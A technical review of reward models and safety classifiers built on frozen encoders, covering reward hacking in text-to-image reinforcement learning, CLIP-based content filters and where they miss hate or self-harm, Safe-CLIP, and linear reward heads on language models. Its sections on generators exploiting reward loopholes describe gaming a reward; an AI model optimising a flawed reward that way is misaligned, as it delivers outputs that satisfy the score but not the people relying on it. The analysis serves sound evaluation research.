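Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro. They trained versions with one billion and seven billion parameters on each of four rewards:

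- HPS, a version of CLIP that its developers fine-tuned to predict which images people prefer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the objects in the prompt appear in the picture
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO combined

Each reward mainly improved what it measured. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes centered on a few objects, which matched the prompts better but looked worse. The combined reward gave more balanced results, but the colors were still unrealistic.

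All four also produced pictures with structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards did not discourage these, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures and checked which picture in each pair each reward scored higher. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had artifacts. The table includes some rewards that they tested on the pairs but did not use to train a generator. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another vision-language encoder, and UnifiedReward is a fine-tuned multimodal language model.

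| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Picture with artifacts higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Grounding DINO and ORM gave the clean picture and the one with artifacts the same score in more than 70% of pairs. Otherwise, they usually scored the clean picture higher. HPS never gave a tie, but it scored the clean picture higher in close to half of pairs, as chance would. The aesthetic predictor, a small head on CLIP, scored the picture with artifacts higher in 58% of pairs, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. Training an image generator on this predictor might therefore make artifacts more common, but Hong and colleagues did not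 test this, and the pictures in a pair may differ in other ways that affect the score.

An object detector and a language model also fail to penalize artifacts, so the failure can't be peculiar to CLIP. HPS is also not a frozen encoder. These results show that a reward can fail to penalize artifacts because nobody built it to detect them, regardless of what its backbone represents.

### What ArtifactReward changed

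Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the model's probability of "no" as a share of its probability for "yes" and "no" together,

R = P(no) / [P(yes) + P(no)].

The model's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. An automatic procedure tests a question on labelled pictures, collects the wrong answers, and has a language model diagnose the errors and rewrite the question. It keeps the versions that make the correct answers most probable. About 200 labelled pictures were enough. One resulting question is about irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

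ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 80% with ties counted as half. If the researchers tuned the question on some of the same pictures, this figure is too high. The result shows that a frozen model could provide information about artifacts when given a suitable question, but not that CLIP's pooled embedding contains that information.

They then trained the generator again with ArtifactReward added to each of the four rewards. The table shows how realistic GPT-4o judged the pictures to be on the WISE benchmark. The original generator scored 0.36 with one billion parameters and 0.55 with seven billion.

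| Training reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case but made the pictures somewhat less attractive in several. With HPS on the smaller model, for instance, the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The overall WISE score, which mostly measures how well a picture fits its prompt, still rose for all four rewards and both model sizes. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark. GPT-4o was not part of the training reward, which makes the scores more trustworthy, although it could share some of Qwen's errors.

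The numbers also help to separate indifference to artifacts from drift toward them. Hong and colleagues describe the artifacts as reward hacking, in which the generator exploits a loophole. But without ArtifactReward, realism rose on the smaller model under every reward. ArtifactReward's score did not rise meaningfully during training on the original rewards, which suggests that the artifacts mostly persisted because nothing discouraged them. The evidence of drift is stronger for HPS on the larger model, where realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47, and to a lesser extent for Grounding DINO. Even there, oversaturated colors, rather than artifacts, may explain part of the drop.

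### Can an unreliable score still teach counting?

The strongest evidence against a pessimistic view of CLIP rewards comes from *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses its method, Mask-GRPO, to train Show-o, a 1.3-billion-parameter image generator, with CLIP as the reward. Show-o improved on the kinds of prompt that CLIP-type encoders handle badly. The table gives scores on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects and their properties. None of the training prompts were in GenEval's style.

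| GenEval category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Counting | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Position | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Binding colors to objects | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Overall | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Luo and colleagues explain this by the way GRPO uses rewards. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of six pictures. The algorithm converts each picture's reward Rⱼ into an advantage,

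Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely. Adding the same amount to every score in a group changes nothing, and neither does multiplying them all by the same positive number. CLIP therefore doesn't need to know whether a picture really shows four vases. It only needs to score pictures with four vases slightly above the others in the group.

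Suppose three pictures with the right count score 0.301 and three with the wrong count score 0.300. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1. In practice, the pictures also differ in style, lighting and background. If these differences give the scores a standard deviation of 0.01, the correlation between the right count and the reward is only 0.5 × 0.001/0.01 = 0.05, by the same formula as for the kneeling pictures. Most individual updates then have little to do with counting. But if the other differences are unrelated to the count, their effects tend to cancel over thousands of groups, while the small advantage for the right count adds up.

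This argument works for near-collisions but not for exact ones, because they have no gap to accumulate. If the average gap is negative, the same process turns a slight bias into drift towards the wrong count.

Two details of the experiment fit this account. Luo and colleagues regenerated any group whose scores were unusually close together, and without this filter the overall GenEval score reached only 0.60. They also left out the KL penalty, and with it the score was 0.62. The formula for the optimal policy implies that a weaker penalty gives small reward gaps more influence, though Luo and colleagues attribute the difference in score to a small model's need to explore.

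They also checked whether CLIP's scores reflect counts, using ten prompts of the form "a photo of four giraffes". For each prompt, they took one correct picture and compared its CLIP score for the true number with its scores for half and double that number. The true number scored highest all ten times, with an average of about 36, against 31 for half and 32 for double. "Four" scored higher than "two" for pictures of four objects but lower for pictures of two, so CLIP was not simply preferring one number word.

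The check uses only ten prompts, and it changes the prompt while keeping the picture fixed. GRPO instead compares pictures generated for the same prompt. The check also halves or doubles the number in the prompt, which is an easier test than distinguishing five clocks from six. A better check would take many pictures generated for the same prompt and measure how often CLIP scores the ones with the right count higher.

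Some of the improvement in color binding may come from pictures including both objects more often. Two objects can't both have the right colors unless both are in the picture, and the share of pictures with both rose from 52% to 90%. If binding had succeeded equally often among those pictures before and after training, its score would have risen from 0.28 to about 0.48, roughly two thirds of the actual gain. By the same calculation, including both objects more often accounts for only about a third of the gain in position. These are rough estimates because GenEval uses different prompts for each category. CLIP's ability to recognize objects therefore probably accounts for much of the progress in binding, but the generator also seems to have learned something about position from a reward that does poorly on spatial captions.

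After training, the generator still got position wrong in 65% of cases and counting in 31%. Training on rewards built from object detectors can give much better results. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) reports scores of 0.99 for position and 0.95 for counting with *Flow-GRPO*, though *Flow-GRPO* was trained on the same kind of reward that GenEval uses and started from a different generator.

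## Which harms do safety classifiers on frozen encoders miss, and why?

Small errors matter less in a safety classifier than in a reward model, because no model is being trained to optimize the classifier's score. But if the classifier cannot detect a kind of harm, that harm gets through every time. Image classifiers built on CLIP tend to do well on sexual and shocking content and worse on hate, harassment and self-harm. Blind spots in CLIP's embeddings could explain this, but so could other factors.

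### Three designs

The image generator Stable Diffusion comes with a filter that compares each picture to a fixed list of concepts. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, put the number at 20, including "nude" and "porn". Each concept k has a vector cₖ from CLIP's text encoder and a threshold tₖ. If x is the picture's embedding, the filter blocks the picture when

cos(x, cₖ) > tₖ for at least one k.

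This design has no trained head. Its developers choose the concepts and the thresholds, and harmful content cannot trigger the filter if its embedding is far from the vectors of all the chosen concepts.

Q16, a classifier widely used in research, replaces the list with two learned vectors, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones. These vectors are soft prompts, meaning that training adjusts them directly instead of computing them from a written sentence. The training data is SMID, a collection of photographs made for research on moral judgment. If the vectors p₊ and p₋ have length 1, Q16 classifies an image as negative when x · (p₋ − p₊) > 0, so it amounts to a linear head without a constant term.

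A third design puts several heads on the same embedding. The multi-headed classifier in *UnsafeBench* has heads for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, all trained on AI-generated pictures. Adding a category requires one more head and some labelled examples, and the existing heads don't change.

### Scores by category

Qu and colleagues searched a public collection of web images and a gallery of AI-generated ones with 158 keywords. They labelled the results by hand and kept 10,146 pictures, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The eleven categories come from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator. They tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models, including GPT-4V. The conventional classifiers were the three above, LAION's sexual-content detector (a linear head on CLIP) and NudeNet, which doesn't use CLIP.

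The benchmark reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags). Averaged over the classifiers that cover each category, F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images and below 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm. These averages include the vision-language models, so they don't measure CLIP heads alone.

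In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) report newer scores for nine of the categories. They trained their vision-language model, SafeGuard-VL, to describe unsafe content and then to judge it against a written policy.

| Category | Best CLIP-based classifier (2024) | GPT-4V (2024) | SafeGuard-VL (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.785 | 0.847 | 0.890 |
| Shocking | 0.784 | 0.839 | 0.790 |
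| Deception | 0.652 | 0.673 | 0.667 |
| Violence | 0.648 | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| Political | 0.600 | 0.780 | 0.749 |
| Illegal activity | 0.571 | 0.780 | 0.620 |
| Hate | 0.533 | 0.423 | 0.506 |
| Health | 0.498 | 0.492 | – |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | 0.590 | 0.552 |
| Harassment | 0.475 | 0.681 | – |
| Spam | – | 0.537 | 0.633 |

Q16, the simple CLIP classifier, still has the best score for hate. Larger models with access to patch tokens have not beaten it, so a better readout alone may not be enough to detect hate reliably.

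However, F1 exaggerates the gap between hate and sexual content if a smaller share of the images in the hate category are unsafe. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. Together with its F1 of 0.533, these rates imply that only about 15% of the images in the hate category were hateful. With the same error rates and an even split, Q16's F1 would be about 0.75. GPT-4V's error rates give almost the same two figures. Still, both models passed the same 58 hateful images as safe, including neo-Nazi and anti-Semitic symbols.

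Other recent tests suggest that the older CLIP filters are now much less accurate than the alternatives. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared the outputs of three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion filter agreed with the labels 59.0% of the time, the multi-headed classifier 73.5%, and a moderation API 89.2%.

Real traffic is harder to classify because most of it is harmless. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and found 2.7% unsafe. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the unsafe posts and had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. The sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so each one caught or missed changes recall by almost four percentage points.

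### Harms that were never on the list

A classifier usually misses kinds of harm that its developers never gave it as a category or label. *SafeVision* (2025) tested existing classifiers on six sets of images, each with one type of unsafe content. The table gives the accuracy of the three classifiers that use trained vectors or heads on CLIP.

| Type of content | Q16 | Multi-headed classifier | LAION detector |
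|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging | 0.765 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| Weapons | 0.670 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sexual content | 0.065 | 0.825 | 0.852 |
| Cigarettes | 0.516 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| Gunmen | 0.139 | 0.242 | 0.000 |
| Violence | 0.639 | 0.449 | 0.151 |

Q16 nearly always misses sexual content, which the other two detect well, and it detects most of the hangings and weapons that those two miss. All three use CLIP embeddings, so CLIP represents both kinds of content, and the failures come from what the developers trained each classifier to detect. Only the gunmen are hard for all three. This could be due to a weakness of the encoder or to the lack of a category for gunmen in all three classifiers.

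Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet and treat an image as unsafe if either flags it. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.665 for this pair on the categories it covers. A vision-language model can instead read its categories from a written policy, as the one in *SafeVision* does. But such a model can lose this flexibility in training. LLaVAGuard, a vision-language model fine-tuned on a fixed set of categories, had an accuracy of zero on the hanging and weapon images.

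Lists can also leave out whole areas of harm. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) started from a common list of 20 categories and a separate collection of 578 harmful concepts. They encoded both with CLIP, sorted the concepts into 30 clusters and turned the eight clusters farthest from the existing categories into new ones, including discrimination and extremist ideologies. Because this method relies on distance in CLIP's embeddings, it would miss an unlisted harm that CLIP places close to a listed category.

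### Harms in the combination of image and text

A picture and a caption can each be harmless alone but hateful together. Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built the Hateful Memes benchmark (2020) around this problem. For many hateful memes, they added benign confounders, which are versions made harmless by a different picture or caption. A classifier that receives only the picture must give the same score to the hateful meme and to the version with a new caption. The best model they tested was right 64.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% for people.

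Giving a linear head both embeddings is only a partial solution. If v is the image embedding and t the text embedding, the score is

s(v, t) = w₁ · v + w₂ · t + b,

and for any two pictures and two captions,

s(v₁, t₁) + s(v₂, t₂) = s(v₁, t₂) + s(v₂, t₁).

Suppose that the first picture is hateful only with the first caption, and the second picture only with the second. Both scores on the left should then be above the threshold and both scores on the right below it, which is impossible because the sums are equal. A head that multiplies features of the picture by features of the caption can separate the four cases, even if both encoders stay frozen. (A single benign confounder does not defeat the linear head, because it can flag a meme only when both parts look suspicious.)

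Many image filters never receive the text that accompanies an image. *ShieldCLIP* introduces a dataset of generated image-text pairs with separate safety labels for the image and the text. In 30.5% of the pairs, the text is unsafe and the image is safe, so a perfect image classifier would pass them. In another 8.4%, the text is safe and the image is unsafe. Separate labels cannot mark a pair that is harmful only in combination, because the image and the text would each be labeled safe.

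Current models' scores on joint image-text safety vary widely from test to test. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) contains 1,181 scenarios in which the risk may come from the text, the image or both, and 2,452 variants that change the safety-critical evidence. Eleven vision-language models judged the severity of the situation correctly in 27.6% to 52.8% of cases. When a change made an unsafe scenario safe, the models adjusted their behavior correctly 30.4% to 58.4% of the time.

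*SingGuard* (2026) reports much better results on eight other benchmarks, with an average F1 of 0.909 for its own model and 0.835 for GPT-5.1. Here the model acts as a judge and receives the user's question, the image and the answer together. The answer may reveal what was harmful about the request, which would make the task easier. *EviSafe* scores how a model behaves when it has to notice the danger itself, and its variants make it harder for the model to succeed just by reacting to a suspicious topic.

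Safety classifiers may also miss harms that depend on a small detail in a picture. *MiSCHiEF* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks mostly use distinct, often overt categories of risk and seldom test whether a model detects the one detail that makes a scene unsafe. A high score for violence is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can handle pictures in which the harm depends on who is holding the knife. CLIP's weak binding could matter in such cases.

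### Poor heads and poor labels

A head can fail on a category it covers because its training examples were too few, too narrow or badly labelled. Training a new head on the same encoder can test this. Qu and colleagues fitted eleven linear heads to CLIP embeddings, one for each category, using 80% of their labelled images. On the remaining 20%, the heads reached an overall F1 of 0.859, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V and 0.844 for a version of LLaVA that they fine-tuned on the same training data.

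So CLIP's pooled embeddings contain most of the information needed to reproduce these labels, and much of the older classifiers' weakness must come from their heads. The score for hate could still be low despite the overall figure. The test images also came from the same keyword searches as the training images, so the heads may have partly learned what images from those searches look like.

Results on other collections support that suspicion. On SMID, the F1 of the linear heads fell to 0.365. Soft prompts fitted to the same training data scored lower than the linear heads on the original test images, at 0.687, but reached 0.623 on SMID. Over five outside collections, the linear heads averaged 0.752, the soft prompts 0.802 and the fine-tuned LLaVA 0.836. The linear heads and soft prompts share an encoder, so the gap between them comes from how each uses the embedding.

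Performance also depends on the type of training image. The LAION detector, which was trained on real images, had an F1 for sexual content of 0.783 on real images and 0.678 on generated ones. The multi-headed classifier, whose heads were fitted to generated images, scored 0.692 on real images and 0.815 on generated ones.

Inconsistent labels limit how well even the best head can perform. The three annotators in *UnsafeBench* reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the errors in the table of scores may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

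Whether a picture counts as unsafe depends on the policy. Piao and colleagues applied five policies, from very permissive to very strict, to the same 62 pairs of pictures, and the share of pictures judged unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. A fixed head computes g(φ(x)) and gives each picture one verdict, so when two policies disagree about a picture, that verdict must be wrong under one of them. To follow different policies, the classifier needs a new head or threshold for each one, or text input that specifies the policy.

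Majumdar and colleagues found that adding Bluesky's specific rules and exceptions to the prompt, without changing the model, improved F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned to detect unsafe content, did worse than the general model it was built from, scoring 0.14 on the random posts compared with 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap.

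### Content that is rare in the training data

If a symbol or an object hardly appears in an encoder's training data, training does little to make the encoder represent it. The most careful evidence about this comes from outside content moderation. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. On average, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than on ordinary web images, with a gap of 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

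Part of this gap comes from the quality of the photographs. Poor lighting alone lowered accuracy by 23 points on one collection and 8 on the other. To isolate the effect of the objects, the researchers used only photographs by blind and low-vision users and compared disability objects, such as guide canes and Braille displays, with everyday objects, such as keys. CLIP chose from 20 object names. In pictures of a single object, it identified disability objects correctly 41.8% of the time and everyday objects 58.9% of the time. In cluttered scenes, its accuracy fell to 25.8% and 50.9%, respectively.

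Massiceti and colleagues then counted how often the objects appear in the captions of three public training sets. After adjusting for the number of names they searched for, they found that the captions mention disability objects 16 to 17 times less often than the others. Training on more web data raised accuracy for both groups of objects but left the gap about the same, probably because a larger crawl contains a similar mix of the two.

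A different readout shows that the frozen embeddings contain much of the information that this pattern suggests is missing. This readout averaged the embeddings of five example pictures of each object and assigned each new picture to the object with the closest average, without using the text encoder.

| Pictures | Readout | Disability objects | Other objects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | Object name | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 points |
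| One object | Five examples | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 points |
| Cluttered | Object name | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 points |
| Cluttered | Five examples | 54.5% | 69.1% | 14.6 points |

On the simple pictures, five examples closed most of the gap. The image encoder could evidently tell a Braille display from other objects, even though the text encoder could not connect it to its name. In cluttered scenes, the examples closed less than half of the gap, and using up to 40 per object did not help more. Rare objects in cluttered scenes are therefore where the pooled embedding is most likely to have lost some information.

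The gap with example pictures also depended on the amount of pretraining data. It was nine to ten times as large for encoders trained on fewer than 100 million images as for those trained on more than a billion. More data apparently improved the image embeddings of rare objects, but the comparison with names did not improve.

An obscure hate symbol is the closest parallel for a safety classifier. A filter that compares pictures with the symbol's name may well fail. A classifier head trained on a few labelled examples might recognise the symbol in clear pictures but still miss it when it is a small tattoo in a crowd. Nobody in these studies counted how often hate symbols appear in CLIP's training data, so the low scores for hate don't prove that rarity is the cause.

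### Encoders made insensitive on purpose

Some developers deliberately reduce an encoder's sensitivity to harmful content, so that image generators and search engines built on it produce less of it. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, state the goal as an equation. Let v* be an unsafe picture, c(v*) the same picture with the unsafe content removed, V₀ the original image encoder and V the new one. They want

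V(v*) ≈ V(c(v*)) ≈ V₀(c(v*)),

and the same for text. The new encoder should give an unsafe picture the embedding of its harmless version. If training achieved this exactly, the two pictures would share a level set, and no head on the new encoder could tell them apart.

Each of the 165,000 training examples contains a real photograph, its caption, and a generated unsafe counterpart of each. One group of loss terms pulls each unsafe item towards the original embeddings of its safe counterparts. For pictures, one of these terms is −cos(V(v*), V₀(v)), where v is the safe photograph, v* is its unsafe counterpart, V is the image encoder being trained, and V₀ is the original encoder. A second group keeps the embeddings of safe items where they were, so that systems built for the original CLIP continue to work.

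Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, found that this training damages the encoder in general. Average accuracy on 11 ordinary classification tasks fell from 74.3% for CLIP to 52.2% for Safe-CLIP. They attribute part of the loss to poorly matched pairs. In one of their examples, the safe counterpart of a caption about a gun on a table next to a child is about a cake next to some fruit. SafeR-CLIP instead moves each unsafe item towards the most similar safe caption in the dataset and that caption's picture. If t* is the unsafe caption, t̂ the safe caption closest to it and T₀ the original text encoder, one of the loss terms is

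log(1 + exp[cos(V(v*), T₀(t*)) − cos(V(v*), T₀(t̂))]),

which is small when the unsafe picture is closer to the safe caption than to its own. With these changes, accuracy on the 11 tasks recovered to 60.2%.

The effect on detection has received less attention. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence from a retrieval test. Each query is an unsafe picture, and the candidates are all the safe and unsafe captions in the test set. CLIP ranked the picture's own unsafe caption first 67.1% of the time and that caption's safe counterpart first 4.6% of the time. For Safe-CLIP, the figures were 32.1% and 19.1%. When one of these two captions ranked first, it was the unsafe one 94% of the time with CLIP and 63% with Safe-CLIP.

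Safe-CLIP therefore makes a harmful picture and its harmless version harder to tell apart, but not impossible. The test also measures only similarity to captions. A head trained on Safe-CLIP's image embeddings might distinguish the two better, but the paper includes no such experiment.

The change also affects systems that use more than the pooled embedding. Yousaf and colleagues replaced LLaVA's image encoder with the modified ones, without retraining the rest, and had it describe real unsafe pictures. On a collection of nude images, the share of descriptions with unsafe content fell from 75.5% to 31.5% with Safe-CLIP and to 25.4% with SafeR-CLIP. This is the intended result for a captioning service, but a moderation system that relied on these descriptions would miss most of the pictures. LLaVA reads patch tokens, so the encoders' training must have changed those too. A retrained LLaVA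 might still detect traces of the unsafe content in them.

*ShieldCLIP*, the successor to Safe-CLIP, redirects only the unsafe part of an image-text pair. Safe-CLIP treated every generated item as unsafe, which would have been wrong for at least one part of 47.7% of the pairs in the new dataset. ShieldCLIP should damage harmless content less, but it still moves harmful inputs to harmless positions in the embedding space, so it doesn't make them easier to detect.

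Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their encoder, HySAC, keeps unsafe content in a separate region, farther from the center of the embedding space than safe content. A search system can move a query towards the center to get safe results, and the distance from the center also serves as a safety score. When the researchers requested unsafe results in the retrieval test, HySAC ranked the right unsafe caption first 80.5% of the time. As a classifier on a mixed set of images, it missed 6.8% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe ones. An encoder can support both safer retrieval and detection if its training separates safe from unsafe content.

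### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can also remove harmful material before they train the encoder, but for CLIP-type models there is little evidence on how this affects detection. Yousaf and colleagues tested a CLIP model whose training data had been filtered for unsafe content. It still returned unsafe captions for 82% to 88% of unsafe image queries, compared with 92% to 96% for the original CLIP and at most 21% for Safe-CLIP. Filtering at that scale seems to have left most of the model's sensitivity to unsafe content intact. The filtered and original models also differ in other ways, so the filter may not be the cause of even the small difference between them.

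A filter removes only what its classifier detects. LAION used Q16 and its own sexual-content detector to report unsafe images in its collections. If developers filtered training data with the same tools, they would remove sexual images much more thoroughly than hate symbols, because those tools have the gaps described above.

Research on language models gives clearer evidence that filtering training data can harm detection. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues trained language models on differently filtered versions of the same text. Removing toxic documents made the models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at identifying it. Removing the least toxic documents improved identification. The researchers did not freeze these models, and even fine-tuning every weight for the task did not fully restore the lost ability.

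*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Li, Chen and colleagues, suggests that classifiers may miss harms that were rare in their encoder's training data. They trained small language models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. With more toxic data, the models represented toxicity along a direction that overlapped less with other features. This should help a linear head detect toxicity without reacting to unrelated properties of the text. The models also produced more toxic text by default, but adjusting their internal vectors reduced it with less damage to their other abilities.

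The best case for filtering training data concerns dangerous knowledge rather than offensive content. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks, and resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. This is a major advantage for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove an external safety classifier.

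The two studies tested different abilities, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Longpre and colleagues tested whether a model can recognize toxic language, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it can supply hazardous information. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. They may also be able to recognize some of it, but that is a guess. A developer who controls the whole system can avoid much of the trade-off by training the generator on filtered data and building the safety classifier on a separate encoder whose training data included the harmful material. The trade-off is harder to avoid when the same network has to generate text and classify it.

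## Do reward heads and probes on frozen language models have the same limit?

CLIP turns a picture into one vector without any information about what the vector will be used for. A language model instead computes a vector for every token at every layer, so a model with 28 layers produces 14,000 vectors for a response of 500 tokens. Each token's vector also depends on the tokens before it. If the prompt comes first, the vectors over the response already reflect the question, the instructions and any picture. A typical reward head averages these vectors at one layer,

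r(x, y) = w · (1/|y|) Σₜ hₜ,

where hₜ is the vector for token t of the response y, and |y| is the number of tokens in it.

The level-set argument still applies, but exact collisions now mostly arise outside the model. Wang and colleagues shorten inputs of more than 4,096 tokens to the first 512 and the last 3,584, so two responses that differ only in the removed middle get the same score. Two users can also send the same request to scan a computer network, one to protect it and the other to break in. If nothing in the text reveals the purpose, the model computes the same vectors for both.

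In other cases, the text usually leaves some trace in the model's vectors, but the model may not have computed the property that the head needs to detect. Suppose two versions of a program differ in one character, and the change creates a security hole. Their vectors differ, but a linear head can flag security holes in general only if the model represents them in a consistent way. The limit therefore depends more on what the model computes from the text than on which details it keeps. A vision-language model has both limits, because its language layers cannot recover details that the image encoder dropped and may not compute what the head needs from the details that remain.

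### Which layer, and which tokens?

With so many vectors available, the choice of readout matters a lot. Li and colleagues found that the best layer for their linear head was always below the last one. It was four layers below the top in the two-billion-parameter (2B) version of Qwen3-VL, six below in the 4B version, and twelve below in the 8B and 32B versions. Moving the 4B model's head off the last layer raised its score by 5.8 points on Multimodal RewardBench, but this may overstate the benefit because they had used the same benchmark to choose the layer. The gain was 2.1 points on VL-RewardBench, which they had not used for that choice.

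*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on probes, found instead that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which acted on the last layer and was the classification task itself. A language model's last layer has to predict the next token, so information about the quality of a response may well be easier to extract from earlier layers.

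There is no general rule for combining tokens either. Li and colleagues lost 7.5 points when they used only the last token instead of the average. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse, with a score of 0.834 for the last token and 0.761 for the average. The prompt in that paper includes a question about whether a response meets a stated criterion, so the model is about to answer at the last token, while Li and colleagues' prompt has no such question. Wang and colleagues got their best results by combining last-token and average vectors from six layers.

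### A small head against larger judges

A linear head on a suitable layer of a frozen model can match a much more expensive judge. The table compares Li and colleagues' head on the 32B model with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three benchmarks of human or model preferences.

| Benchmark | Head on frozen Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| VL-RewardBench | 72.4% | 65.8% |
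| MMRB2 | 59.9% | 59.7% |

Only the lead on VL-RewardBench is statistically clear, but the head was trained only on altered captions, not on human preferences. The head did not extract everything the model could work out, since the same backbone did better on MMRB2 when it judged by generating text. Li and colleagues compared the two only on that benchmark.

When trained on 15,000 curated pairs instead of altered captions, a head on the frozen 2B model correctly ranked only 55% of held-out curated pairs. Training the whole model raised this to 64% and raised overall accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench by 11 points, to 68.6%. But a head trained on 15,000 altered captions scored 68.2% on that benchmark with the model still frozen, so changing the training pairs alone achieves most of the benchmark gain.

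### Equal benchmark scores, different rewards

The choice of training pairs can also change what a head rewards without changing its benchmark score. With the usual penalty on the squared length of w, Li and colleagues show that the best weights satisfy

w = (β/λ) E[σ(−β w · d) d],

where d = h⁺ − h⁻ is the difference between the vectors of the preferred and the rejected response, λ is the strength of the penalty, and β sets the scale of the scores. The factor σ(−β w · d) is the probability that the head assigns to the wrong order. The weights are therefore an average of the differences in the training pairs, with more weight on pairs that the head still finds hard.

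To test this, Li and colleagues measured how much each altered caption lowered CLIP's image-text similarity. They trained one head on the quarter of pairs with the largest drop and another on the quarter with the smallest. On the 2B model, the large-drop head scored 59.7% on Multimodal RewardBench and the small-drop head scored 60.3%. The small-drop head did better on the part of VL-RewardBench about hallucination, meaning claims that the picture does not support (78.4% against 72.0%), but worse on questions that require reasoning (56.8% against 63.4%). On the 4B model, the large-drop head did better on hallucination, at 76.5% against 72.1%.

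This is good evidence that a benchmark score does not identify the reward, but weak evidence about CLIP's blind spots. The captions average 150 words, and CLIP accepts only 77 tokens. The researchers drew the "CLIP-blind" set from the 43% of all pairs in which the altered word came after that limit, so CLIP never received the edits in that set, whatever concept they involved. A late edit also changes fewer of the vectors in the average, because it cannot affect the vectors of earlier tokens.

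A head can also learn to rely on response length by accident. On the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%, although both were trained the same way. Li and colleagues attribute both results to length. In a related set of heads, the correlation between the head's score and response length was −0.57 for the 2B model and +0.44 for the 8B model. A developer who looked only at the 2B result could easily conclude that the head judged safety almost perfectly, when it was favoring short answers.

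A reward head can even learn to recognize who wrote a response. Li and colleagues trained one to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same pictures, and it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. When they used it to choose among 16 generated captions, the ones it picked had more hallucinations than captions picked at random.

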